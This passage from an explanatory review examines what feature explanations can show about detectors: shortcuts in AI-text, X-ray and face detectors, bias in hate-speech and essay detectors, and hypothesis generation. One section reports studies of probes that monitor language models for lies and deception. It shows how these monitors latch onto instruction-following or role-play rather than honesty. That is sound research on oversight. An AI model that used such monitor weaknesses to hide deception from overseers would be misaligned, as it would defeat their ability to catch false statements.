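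Paragraph count, the top feature in COLING, may depend on how a website or a collector stored the line breaks. The human texts that the random forest wrongly flagged had a median of one paragraph, compared with 17 for those it passed. An analyst could test directly whether paragraph breaks affect the result by joining the paragraphs of a text that the detector passes, without changing any words, and running the detector again.

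The averages also suggest that one feature was measured differently in the two datasets. Diversity of parts of speech, the top feature in PAN, averages 2.3 for human texts there but 12.0 in COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues define it as an entropy, and an entropy of 12 bits would require at least 4,096 categories, far more than English has parts of speech. The COLING figure looks more like a count of the different parts of speech in a text. If the PAN detectors were given such numbers in the transfer test, part of their failure came from the change in measurement rather than from how people and machines write.

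Some of what the PAN detectors learnt carries over to Ghostbuster. The best single PAN detector had an average F1 of 64.0 there, but combining all four classifiers raised this to 94.6. So a failed transfer test shows that a particular detector is unreliable on the new data, but finding out why requires further tests.

### Lies told by language models

A probe that detects lies is harder to inspect because it reads thousands of internal activations, and its weights for them have no names like "paragraph count". Any suspicion that it relies on the wrong signals has to come from its training examples. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, noticed that in many training sets the lies differ from the truthful answers in ways besides honesty. For instance, researchers often obtain lies by instructing the model to be dishonest, so a probe can succeed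 by recognising the instruction.

They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's answer in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant. To collect examples, they asked three language models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as an assistant and once while playing one of 15 characters who reject the relevant facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a citizen from *Star Trek*, which produced 8,916 responses in total.

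The team tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. In one test, each answer came after the instruction that had produced it, so a probe could do well by detecting role-play. In a stricter test, the true and false answers both came after the same instruction to play the character.

Three more tests reversed links that usually hold between truth and something else:

- **Likelihood:** Models usually find true answers more probable. Here the model saw a long game that rewarded false answers, after which it expected another false one.
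- **Persona belief:** The instructions described a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and allowed the reply to agree or disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The instructions demanded an answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets, and a wrong one came in square brackets.

Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that gets every comparison backwards scores 0. The results are for Llama 3.3 70B, and each earlier probe has the name of the researchers who designed it.

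| Probe | Training contrast | Characters, separate instructions | Characters, shared instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements outside a conversation | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements as a model's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
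| Zou RepE | Statements after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
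| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | Facts, negated facts and answers that disobey an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.901, but this fell to 0.328 when both answers followed the same instruction. Every earlier probe except Self-Description did worse than guessing on the compliance test. Self-Description is not a real exception, because its scores on persona belief are entirely backwards. Reversing its scores to correct this would give it 0.044 on compliance, almost the same as the MacDiarmid probe.

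The researchers trained their own probe with added questions that came with an order to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the truth was yes. In these examples the true answer violates the order and is improbable, so the probe can't use obedience or probability as a substitute for truth. Its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising. The characters were not in its training data, so its scores of at least 0.900 on them in all three language models are better evidence.

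Compliance doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. Among the earlier probes, DolusChat has the worst compliance score but the best score with a shared instruction, even though telling the truth under that instruction also means disobeying it. Obeying a rule about brackets may be a poor stand-in for staying in character. On another model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with a shared instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

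False alarms can also show that a probe relies on the wrong signal. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes on falsehoods that were not meant to fool anyone. Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of responses when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting a line as an actor. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased deceptive lines. The acting task also used lines from deceptive scenarios, so the probes must be responding to the framing as well as the words.

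The two studies define a probe's mistakes differently. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of its answers and the other flagged 4%. Gupta and colleagues treat these answers as honest because the peasant believes them, so the first probe is wrong by their definition. The stress tests define a peasant's false answer as a lie, which a probe should flag. Monitoring for false information that might reach users requires the stress tests' definition, while searching for models that intend to mislead requires something closer to Gupta and colleagues' definition.

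Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that even intentional deception takes several distinct forms. They trained each probe on the same factual statements, preceded by a different pair of honest and deceptive instructions. Sixteen of the pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and bluffing. Across ten datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

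That last figure is inflated because they chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test on new examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds, but it was among the three best probes for only 8. The specialised probes therefore seem to detect something they share as well as what sets them apart.

Among 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues infer that such probes detect an intention to deceive. But changing the instructions also changes which answer obeys them. In one of their examples, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson is told to protect the company's reputation but answers a question truthfully. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer, as a probe that tracked compliance would.

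### Disease in X-rays

Researchers in medical imaging found the same problem years earlier. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, though the Indiana figure is uncertain because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there.

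The pneumonia network could have been using the hospital as a shortcut. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of images from the two sources, and its heat maps highlighted details such as the labels technicians use to mark left and right. When Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network within one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, its AUROCs were only 0.805 and 0.733.

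They then tested the idea by drawing training samples in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or much more common at one. The imbalance improved the network's performance on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. Because the researchers set the imbalance themselves, this is good evidence that it caused the inflated scores.

COVID-19 made the problem worse. Because the disease was new, researchers often took X-rays of infected and uninfected people from different datasets. A network can then "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology", a researcher told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a typical collection, with 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 of patients with other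 kinds of pneumonia from before the pandemic. Any change in equipment or imaging practice between the two periods would also distinguish the two groups.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, audited hundreds of networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first saw performance drop on new datasets and then looked for shortcuts. Saliency maps and artificially generated images indicated that the networks often relied on parts of the X-ray outside the lungs.

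Testing a detector at another hospital doesn't always expose a shortcut, because DeGrave and colleagues found that the shortcut may work there too. This can happen with chest drains, which doctors insert to treat collapsed lungs, so the two appear together in many hospitals. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that detectors of collapsed lungs did worse on two public datasets when researchers excluded the images with drains. A detector that relies on drains may therefore pass the test at a new hospital but miss the patients who most need it, those nobody has diagnosed or treated yet. An explanation that highlights the drain can reveal this problem.

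### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations before using such systems. But a doctor who sees a highlighted drain already knows what it is and why it matters. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for.

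Researchers planted shortcuts in three image tasks, one of which was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. In one version, every training image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. The researchers counted a network as flawed only if adding the tag changed its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also trained networks without this flaw, whose answers changed in this way less than 10% of the time.

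When an image contained the tag, four attribution methods highlighted it fairly well for the flawed network. Their maps had similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the methods also tended to highlight the tag for the sound network, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. To check, an analyst could remove the tag and see whether the network's answer changes.

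An analyst learns even less from an image without the tag, because no map can highlight something that isn't there. For three of the four methods, the flawed and sound networks produced rather different maps of such images. But an analyst with only the flawed network couldn't make this comparison, and the difference wouldn't point to a tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even on images that contained it.

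Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the predictions of a flawed classifier gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3, so explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject it. After a warning about possible shortcuts, only the group that saw results from TCAV gave a median as low as 2. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by a person, such as stripes, influences a prediction.

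A list of named features has a similar limit. Pudasaini and colleagues could notice paragraph count because it was one of their 38 features. If the human texts had also contained an unusual kind of quotation mark, no feature would have recorded it separately, and SHAP could at most have shown its effect on the punctuation count.

In reply to Adebayo and colleagues, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on this task. One promising approach is to look for patterns across many explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites earlier work that grouped similar attribution maps and uncovered shortcuts that were not known in advance. Its own method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and tests whether the rankings differ between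 models.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. This exposed shortcuts, based on small patches, that conventional attributions had missed. The approach suits the missing-tag case, since training images with the tag may still determine the classification of an image without it.

Some newer methods still require some prior knowledge about the shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) maps how shortcuts vary across images, but it starts from sensitive attributes the auditor has already identified. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests explanation methods with a known shortcut, a coloured block that the researchers added to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points. As a network relies more on the block, a good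 explanation method should assign less importance to the real content of the image.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for detectors that receive both an image and a text. The method measures how much each contributes to a prediction and flags inputs where the balance is unusual, so an auditor doesn't need to know what the shortcut looks like. In tests with planted shortcuts, it flagged every case with the shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with it in the text, with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it flagged 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised false alarms on 4.4% of normal inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in another.

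These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and included only shortcuts that the detectors were known to follow. The method also needs a reference population to define what is usual. If a shortcut appears in most of the reference inputs, a detector's reliance on it will look normal.

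## What can explanations establish about bias in a detector?

Shortcuts often hurt some people more than others. If an essay detector treats simple vocabulary as a sign of machine authorship, it will wrongly flag many students who are still learning English. Most people would call that detector biased, but the word has several meanings. Maghool and Ceravolo argue in *The Gold in Bias* (2026) that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference standard and is not an objective property of a system. An auditor therefore has to choose the standard before looking for evidence.

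Bias can mean that a detector wrongly flags human-written essays by one group more often than those by another. To show this, an auditor needs only the detector's verdicts on correctly labelled essays from both groups.

Bias can also mean that the detector relies on a marker of group membership, such as the word "Muslim" in a post, or on a stand-in for it, such as a postcode where most residents belong to one ethnic group. This is a claim about the detector, and editing the input can test it.

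In a third sense, bias is discrimination, meaning that belonging to a group changes what happens to a person. Suppose a detector flags an essay by a student who did not grow up speaking English. Editing the essay cannot show whether the detector would have flagged her work if she had, because she would have written a different essay, perhaps at a different school and on a different topic. The auditor needs a causal model that specifies which of these differences count, or a study designed to isolate one of them. For example, a school could give teachers identical essays under randomly assigned names and record which ones they run through the detector. This would measure how a name affects the risk of an accusation, but not the effects of other differences associated with a student's native language.

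### A gap in error rates and its causes

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 essays written by native speakers of English and 80 of 1,000 written by non-native speakers. The false positive rates are 2% and 8%, and the gap is about six times its standard error, so chance is an implausible explanation. We can conclude that the error rates in this population are unequal without using SHAP or making a causal claim.

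The reason matters to anyone who wants to close the gap. In this made-up sample, 800 of the native speakers' essays are long, compared with 200 of the others. The same totals could arise in at least two ways:

| Essays | Native speakers flagged | Non-native speakers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
| Case A, long essays | 0 of 800 (0%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Case A, short essays | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
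| Case B, long essays | 16 of 800 (2%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Case B, short essays | 4 of 200 (2%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |

If the school stops checking short essays, it eliminates every false accusation in Case A, but the rates in Case B stay at 2% and 8%. An explanation that ranks length highly could prompt an auditor to split the table by length, but the auditor needs the counts to tell whether length accounts for the gap.

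Even Case A does not settle whether the detector discriminates. Non-native students may write less because writing in English takes them longer, and their language background would then lead to false accusations through its effect on length. Or the texts may differ in length because whoever compiled the collection took timed exam essays from one group and homework from the other. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticises earlier work for looking for inequality only in attributes of the writer, such as language status or dialect, when the conditions in which people write can also affect a detector's verdict.

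### Group words in hate speech detection

A hate speech detector may score a post differently depending on which group it mentions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether explanations can reveal this. They used two collections of online comments and looked at words for race (black or white), gender (female or male) and religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence of hate speech.

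The researchers trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect hate speech using labelled comments. They also asked three chat models, Llama 3.2 3B and two sizes of Qwen3, whether a comment was hate speech. They explained the models' predictions with 16 variants of common attribution methods, including SHAP, gradients, attention weights and occlusion, which deletes a word and records how the score changes.

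To decide how biased a prediction was, they swapped the group words. If a comment $x$ mentions group $g$, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment rewritten to mention group $g'$, its individual unfairness is

$$IU(x)=\left|\,f_{\hat y}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}f_{\hat y}\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\right|,$$

where $f_{\hat y}$ is the probability that the detector gives to the label it chose for the original comment, and $G$ is the set of groups. If a detector is 70% sure that a comment about Muslims is hateful, but 50% sure for Christians and 60% sure for Jews, the individual unfairness is $|70-55|=15$ percentage points. The measure can miss some bias when there are three groups, because it averages over the alternatives. If the other two probabilities were 60% and 80%, it would be zero.

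The researchers compared this measure with the attribution of the group word, using the largest attribution if a comment had several such words. In one test, they flagged the half of 4,000 predictions by the smaller Qwen3 model on comments about race in which a gradient method gave the group words the most weight. Swapping the group changed the model's confidence by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger language model, to judge which of the same 4,000 predictions relied on bias. It flagged 399, and the average change was 4.42 points for those and 2.35 for the rest.

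The gradient flag is still a rough guide. Among predictions with the same label about the same group, its average correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.194. Methods that used only the size of a word's influence did much better than their variants that also had to capture its direction. Occlusion worked best for BERT, which is unsurprising because deleting a group word changes the input much as swapping it does.

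Explanations were less useful for choosing the fairest of several detectors. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3, in each case an ordinary version and others modified to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by the average attribution of group words in up to 500 validation comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as swapping the group words in the validation comments and measuring the unfairness directly. For the chat models, the direct measurement ranked the versions perfectly. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model's attributions behave, which makes attributions hard to compare between versions.

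Neither the attributions nor the fairness measurements on validation comments predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance. A detector's reliance on group words can even fall while these gaps grow, so an auditor who checks only reliance could mistake a harmful change for an improvement. One way to reduce bias is to add copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. For BERT and race, this reduced average individual unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about black and white people grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in the rate of missed hate speech grew from 10.04 to 18.45 points.

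The third use of explanations was in training. The researchers added a penalty for large attributions on group words, so that a detector minimised

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha L_{\text{debias}},$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures its errors and $L_{\text{debias}}$ the average attribution of the group words. They chose the strength of the penalty, $\alpha$, by looking for a good balance of accuracy and fairness on validation comments. The penalty consistently narrowed the gap in missed hate speech for race, gender and religion. For race it also reduced individual unfairness. In most cases accuracy fell little or not at all, and for gender one gradient-based version improved it. An earlier study had found such penalties much less helpful, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to having chosen $\alpha$ for fairness rather than for accuracy alone.

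### Artificial faces

Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, asked whether detectors of AI-generated face images miss more fakes when the face has a particular attribute, such as a beard, blonde hair or heavy makeup. They used two image generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, to produce four images for each of the 46,656 combinations of the attributes they studied.

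For each of 25 attributes, the researchers took faces that matched on all the other attributes and compared the share of fakes that a detector caught with and without that attribute, then averaged the differences. With five detectors and two generators, this made $25\times5\times2=250$ comparisons. At the usual 1% level, two or three would look significant by chance alone, so the researchers required a $p$-value below $0.01/250=0.00004$.

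By this strict standard, 100 of the 250 differences were significant. Baldness and the absence of makeup each made a difference in eight of the ten combinations of detector and generator. The largest gaps in the share of fakes caught were around five percentage points. Matching the faces could change whether a difference was significant. For heavy makeup, with one detector and StyleGAN as the generator, an ordinary comparison of the two groups gave a $p$-value of 0.72, while the matched comparison gave one below 0.001.

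The counts alone show that the error rates are unequal, without any explanation of the detectors. All the images were fake, so the comparisons show which fakes a detector misses but not whose real images it wrongly flags.

Lamsaf and colleagues then looked for the source of the bias. Different detectors had different biases on the same images, so they concluded that the generators were not responsible. Four of the detectors had learnt from the same dataset, and the researchers correlated each one's bias for an attribute with how common the attribute was in that dataset:

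| Test images | Xception | UIA-ViT | CNN-LSTM | CapsuleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 0.03 | −0.16 | 0.63 | −0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion | −0.93 | −0.81 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

They saw no strong positive correlation and inferred that imbalance in the training data was not the source of the bias either, which left the detectors' design as the remaining explanation. But two detectors had very strong negative correlations (−0.93 and −0.81) on Stable Diffusion fakes. The more common an attribute was in training, the worse these detectors did on fakes that had it. This could happen if the attribute was common mainly among the real faces, so the detectors learnt to associate it with real people. The same two detectors show almost no such pattern on StyleGAN images, which suggests that the generator matters after all.

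The explanations in this study are maps of the image regions that influenced each score. When the researchers changed a face from a woman's to a man's, the maps for two detectors shifted, sometimes towards the background, while those for a detector called NPR stayed much the same. NPR was also less biased on this attribute, and Lamsaf and colleagues take this as support for their view that design is responsible for the bias. But NPR was the only detector trained on a different dataset, so its design, its training data or both could explain the difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by training each design on several datasets whose proportions they control, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia cases at two hospitals.

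### Text detectors and non-native writers

The best-known claim of bias in a text detector comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-generated. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review covering medical students, reports a similar gap across six experiments, with medians of 55.7% and 3.2%.

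Liang and colleagues suspected that the detectors were responding to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict a text's wording. To test this, they had ChatGPT edit the essays. Enriching the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays lowered their false positive rate to 11.77%, and simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised theirs to 56.65%. These results are good evidence that wording affected the scores, but they don't show how much of the original gap came from wording, because the two groups also differed in age, country and task. The sample was also small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

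Larger studies have since found a smaller and less consistent gap. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. They tested four attributes: gender, race, economic status and whether the student was still learning English. In 12 of the 64 combinations of detector and attribute, the attribute had a statistically significant link with the detector's errors and accounted for at least 5% of what their statistical model could explain. Most detectors were more likely to flag English learners, but usually by a small margin, and the link met both conditions for only four detectors. Desklib, the most accurate detector, gave English learners and other students almost identical average scores.

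The statistical model adjusts for the length and perplexity of each essay, which helps to show whether anything else about learners' essays affects the detectors. But if detectors flag learners for predictable wording, the adjustment removes part of the effect that a student would complain about. Someone studying discrimination would have to decide whether to adjust for predictable wording or treat it as one of the ways language background leads to accusations.

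The study also found that seven detectors disproportionately flagged non-White learners, while only one disproportionately flagged White learners. Sample size may explain part of this difference. The study included 9,443 essays by non-White learners and 1,221 by White learners, and a gap of the same size is harder to detect in a smaller group.

Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that the main victims are native speakers who write formally. One detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students at its default threshold and gave the median essay a 99.5% probability of being machine-written. Essays by non-native writers were much easier to tell apart from machine text. Some results from Stowe and colleagues fit this account, since several of their detectors were more likely to flag essays by students who were not economically disadvantaged.

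When Smirnov corrected the grammar of non-native essays, their scores rose by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times as much as for fluent native writing. Both this result and the seemingly contrary one from Liang and colleagues fit the idea that detectors respond to predictable text. Correct grammar makes a text more predictable, while a richer vocabulary makes it less so. Whether non-native writers fare worse than native ones may therefore depend on which native writers an auditor compares them with, and on how much editing help each group had.

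Professional editing affects detectors differently. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with versions that native-speaking editors had corrected. The author and the content stayed the same, so changes in the scores must come from the editing. After editing, MAGE, RADAR and BiScope gave lower machine scores on average, while Fast-DetectGPT, LastDE+ and RoBERTa gave higher ones. For most detectors, heavier editing went with a larger shift.

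The 13 detectors had false positive rates ranging from 0% to 100% on manuscripts from before ChatGPT, although these rates depend heavily on the thresholds the researchers chose. The study can't measure a gap between native and non-native writers because it has no manuscripts by native writers. One of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the data.

Companies that sell detectors report much lower error rates. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flags 0.032% of texts in second-language English, compared with 0.01% of texts overall. Although these are the companies' own figures, *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also concludes that carefully developed detectors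 need not be biased against non-native writers. The 61% from 2023 is a poor estimate for a current detector, and a school should ask for error rates on texts like those its own students write. The benchmark *BAID* (2025) tests detectors for bias on other characteristics, including age, dialect, formality and political leaning.

Smirnov's study also shows why the remedy for a gap depends on its cause. The predictable wording that leads detectors to flag formal human writing also helps them recognise text from language models that were not in their training data. One detector, set to catch 90% of such text, flagged 69% of formal human writing from an unfamiliar source. Smirnov tried six families of remedies, and none reduced the false accusations while preserving the ability to recognise unfamiliar models. One method that trained a detector to ignore predictability cut its detection score on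 unfamiliar models from 0.76 to 0.16. The only solution Smirnov found was to train on labelled examples of formal human writing, which developers would have to collect for every group they want to protect.

### When explanations mislead a fairness audit

A partial dependence plot shows the average score when an analyst sets one feature to the same value in every input. If the line for a group marker is flat, an auditor may conclude that the detector ignores it. But opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose half of all posts are about politics and half about sport, and a hate speech detector gives these scores:

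| Topic | Post mentions Muslims | Post mentions Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 70 | 50 |
| Sport | 30 | 50 |
| Average (partial dependence) | 50 | 50 |

The plot is flat, although swapping the group changes every post's score by 20 points. A separate curve for each post would show these changes. If 90% of the posts about Muslims concern politics, their actual average score is $0.9\times70+0.1\times30=66$, compared with 50 for posts about Christians. The M-plot, which averages only over posts that really mention each group, would show this difference. But it could also show a difference for a detector that ignored group words and responded only to the topic, so it can't replace the swap.

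An auditor would also see a flat line for a detector that uses a stand-in, such as postcode or vocabulary, because changing the marker leaves the stand-in unchanged. An explanation supplied by a detector's owner may hide what the detector actually relies on. Explanations can also become less informative when nobody intends to deceive. After Wang and colleagues trained detectors to give group words small attributions, explanations based on attention became much worse at identifying biased predictions, while occlusion and most methods based on the size of gradients still worked.

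Conversely, a large attribution for a protected attribute does not prove that a detector is unfair. The attribute may be a suppressor, which helps the detector only by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose a detector looks for anaemia using sex and the level of haemoglobin, a blood protein that is normally higher in men. In this invented example, healthy men average 150 grams per litre and healthy women 135, anaemia lowers the level by 25 in both, and individual levels vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10. Anaemia is equally common in men and women, so sex alone cannot help predict who has it.

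| Detector | Healthy women flagged | Healthy men flagged | Anaemic women missed | Anaemic men missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sex, flags anyone below 130 | 31% | 2% | 2% | 31% |
| Uses sex, flags women below 122.5 and men below 137.5 | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |

SHAP would attribute part of the output to sex in the detector that uses it, and changing the recorded sex would change some patients' results. That detector is biased if bias means relying on a group marker, but if bias means unequal error rates, the biased detector is the one that ignores sex, which misses almost a third of the men with anaemia.

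## How do explanations lead to hypotheses, and how do these fare when tested?

An explanation that cannot establish a cause can still help researchers decide where to look for one. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 measurable properties of blood contribute to a disease, and a laboratory can test only 50. If it picks them at random, it has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the 20. If it instead tests 50 properties listed in a detector's explanation, and five of them contribute to the disease, it will find five causes, although the other 45 experiments will find nothing.

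In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) point out that scientists test ideas with formal methods but come up with them informally. They propose using algorithms to find ideas too, since an algorithm can detect patterns in images or text that nobody has thought to measure. They accept that this will miss causes that leave no visible correlation. They also think a spurious correlation can be worth finding, because it is useful to learn what produced it.

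### From pattern to hypothesis

Getting from an explanation to a tested hypothesis takes five steps:

1. Extract a pattern that predicts the target.
2. Describe the pattern in words.
3. Check on unseen cases that the description picks out the same cases as the pattern.
4. Test in a new sample whether cases that fit the description differ in the target.
5. Test whether changing the feature changes the target.

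Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built HypotheSAEs, a tool that automates the search and the wording for collections of text. One of their datasets comes from Upworthy, a news site that tested several headlines for the same article by showing each reader one at random. They wanted to know which features of a headline predict more clicks.

The tool converts each headline into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and a sparse autoencoder converts these into features that are each active for only a few headlines. A regression then selects the 20 features that best predict which of two headlines got more clicks. For each feature, a language model compares headlines that activate the feature strongly with headlines that activate it weakly, and generates candidate concepts that separate the two groups, such as "mentions being surprised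 or shocked". A second model labels which of 200 sample texts contain each concept, and the tool keeps the concept that best matches the feature.

A loose description can lose the association that made the feature interesting. Let $Z=1$ when the feature is active and $\hat Z=1$ when the text contains the described concept. The separation score of the concept is the difference it makes to the average target:

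$$S(\hat Z)=\bigl|E[Y\mid \hat Z=1]-E[Y\mid \hat Z=0]\bigr|.$$

Movva and colleagues prove that, for a target between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat Z)\ \ge\ S(Z)-\frac{1-\min\{\text{recall},\,\text{precision}\}}{\min\{P(\hat Z=0),\,P(Z=0)\}}.$$

Recall is the share of texts activating the feature that also contain the concept, and precision is the share of texts containing the concept that also activate the feature. Suppose the feature has a separation score of 0.20, and the feature and concept each occur in 10% of texts. If recall and precision are both 95%, the concept's score is at least $0.20-0.05/0.9\approx0.14$. If they are both 70%, the lower bound falls to $0.20-0.30/0.9\approx-0.13$, so the concept may not predict the target at all.

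To test the hypotheses, a language model marked the 20 concepts in texts that had not been used in the search, and the researchers entered all 20 into one regression. Fifteen significantly predicted clicks. The researchers also applied the tool to restaurant reviews and to speeches in the US Congress, and in total 45 of the 60 hypotheses passed. For three competing methods, the totals were 24, 23 and 20. In a separate test with known answers, the tool recovered two of five Wikipedia topics exactly and described the others too narrowly or too broadly. For example, it named New York State routes when the topic was roads in the northeastern United States.

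Headlines that mentioned surprise got more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question got fewer. Upworthy assigned headlines at random, so a reliable difference in clicks between two headlines for the same article is an effect of the headlines. But Upworthy didn't randomize surprise separately from a headline's other features. A headline that mentions surprise may also be vaguer or promise a video, so surprise is still only a candidate cause.

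An association can pass the test and still be misinterpreted. Among the significant hypotheses about Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" was the strongest sign of a Republican speaker. The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and the majority's leaders make many of the routine procedural requests. The phrase may therefore be a sign of the majority party. If so, it should have become a sign of Democrats when they took control in 2007.

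*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can name other variables in advance, such as policy area or time period. The selection step then picks features that predict the target once these variables are taken into account. This helps only with confounders that the researchers have named.

Some of the researchers behind HypotheSAEs think sparse autoencoders are best used for discovery. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept that other methods may work better when people already know which concept they want to detect or change, but argue that those methods are less suited to listing concepts nobody has thought of yet.

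### Patterns that have no name yet

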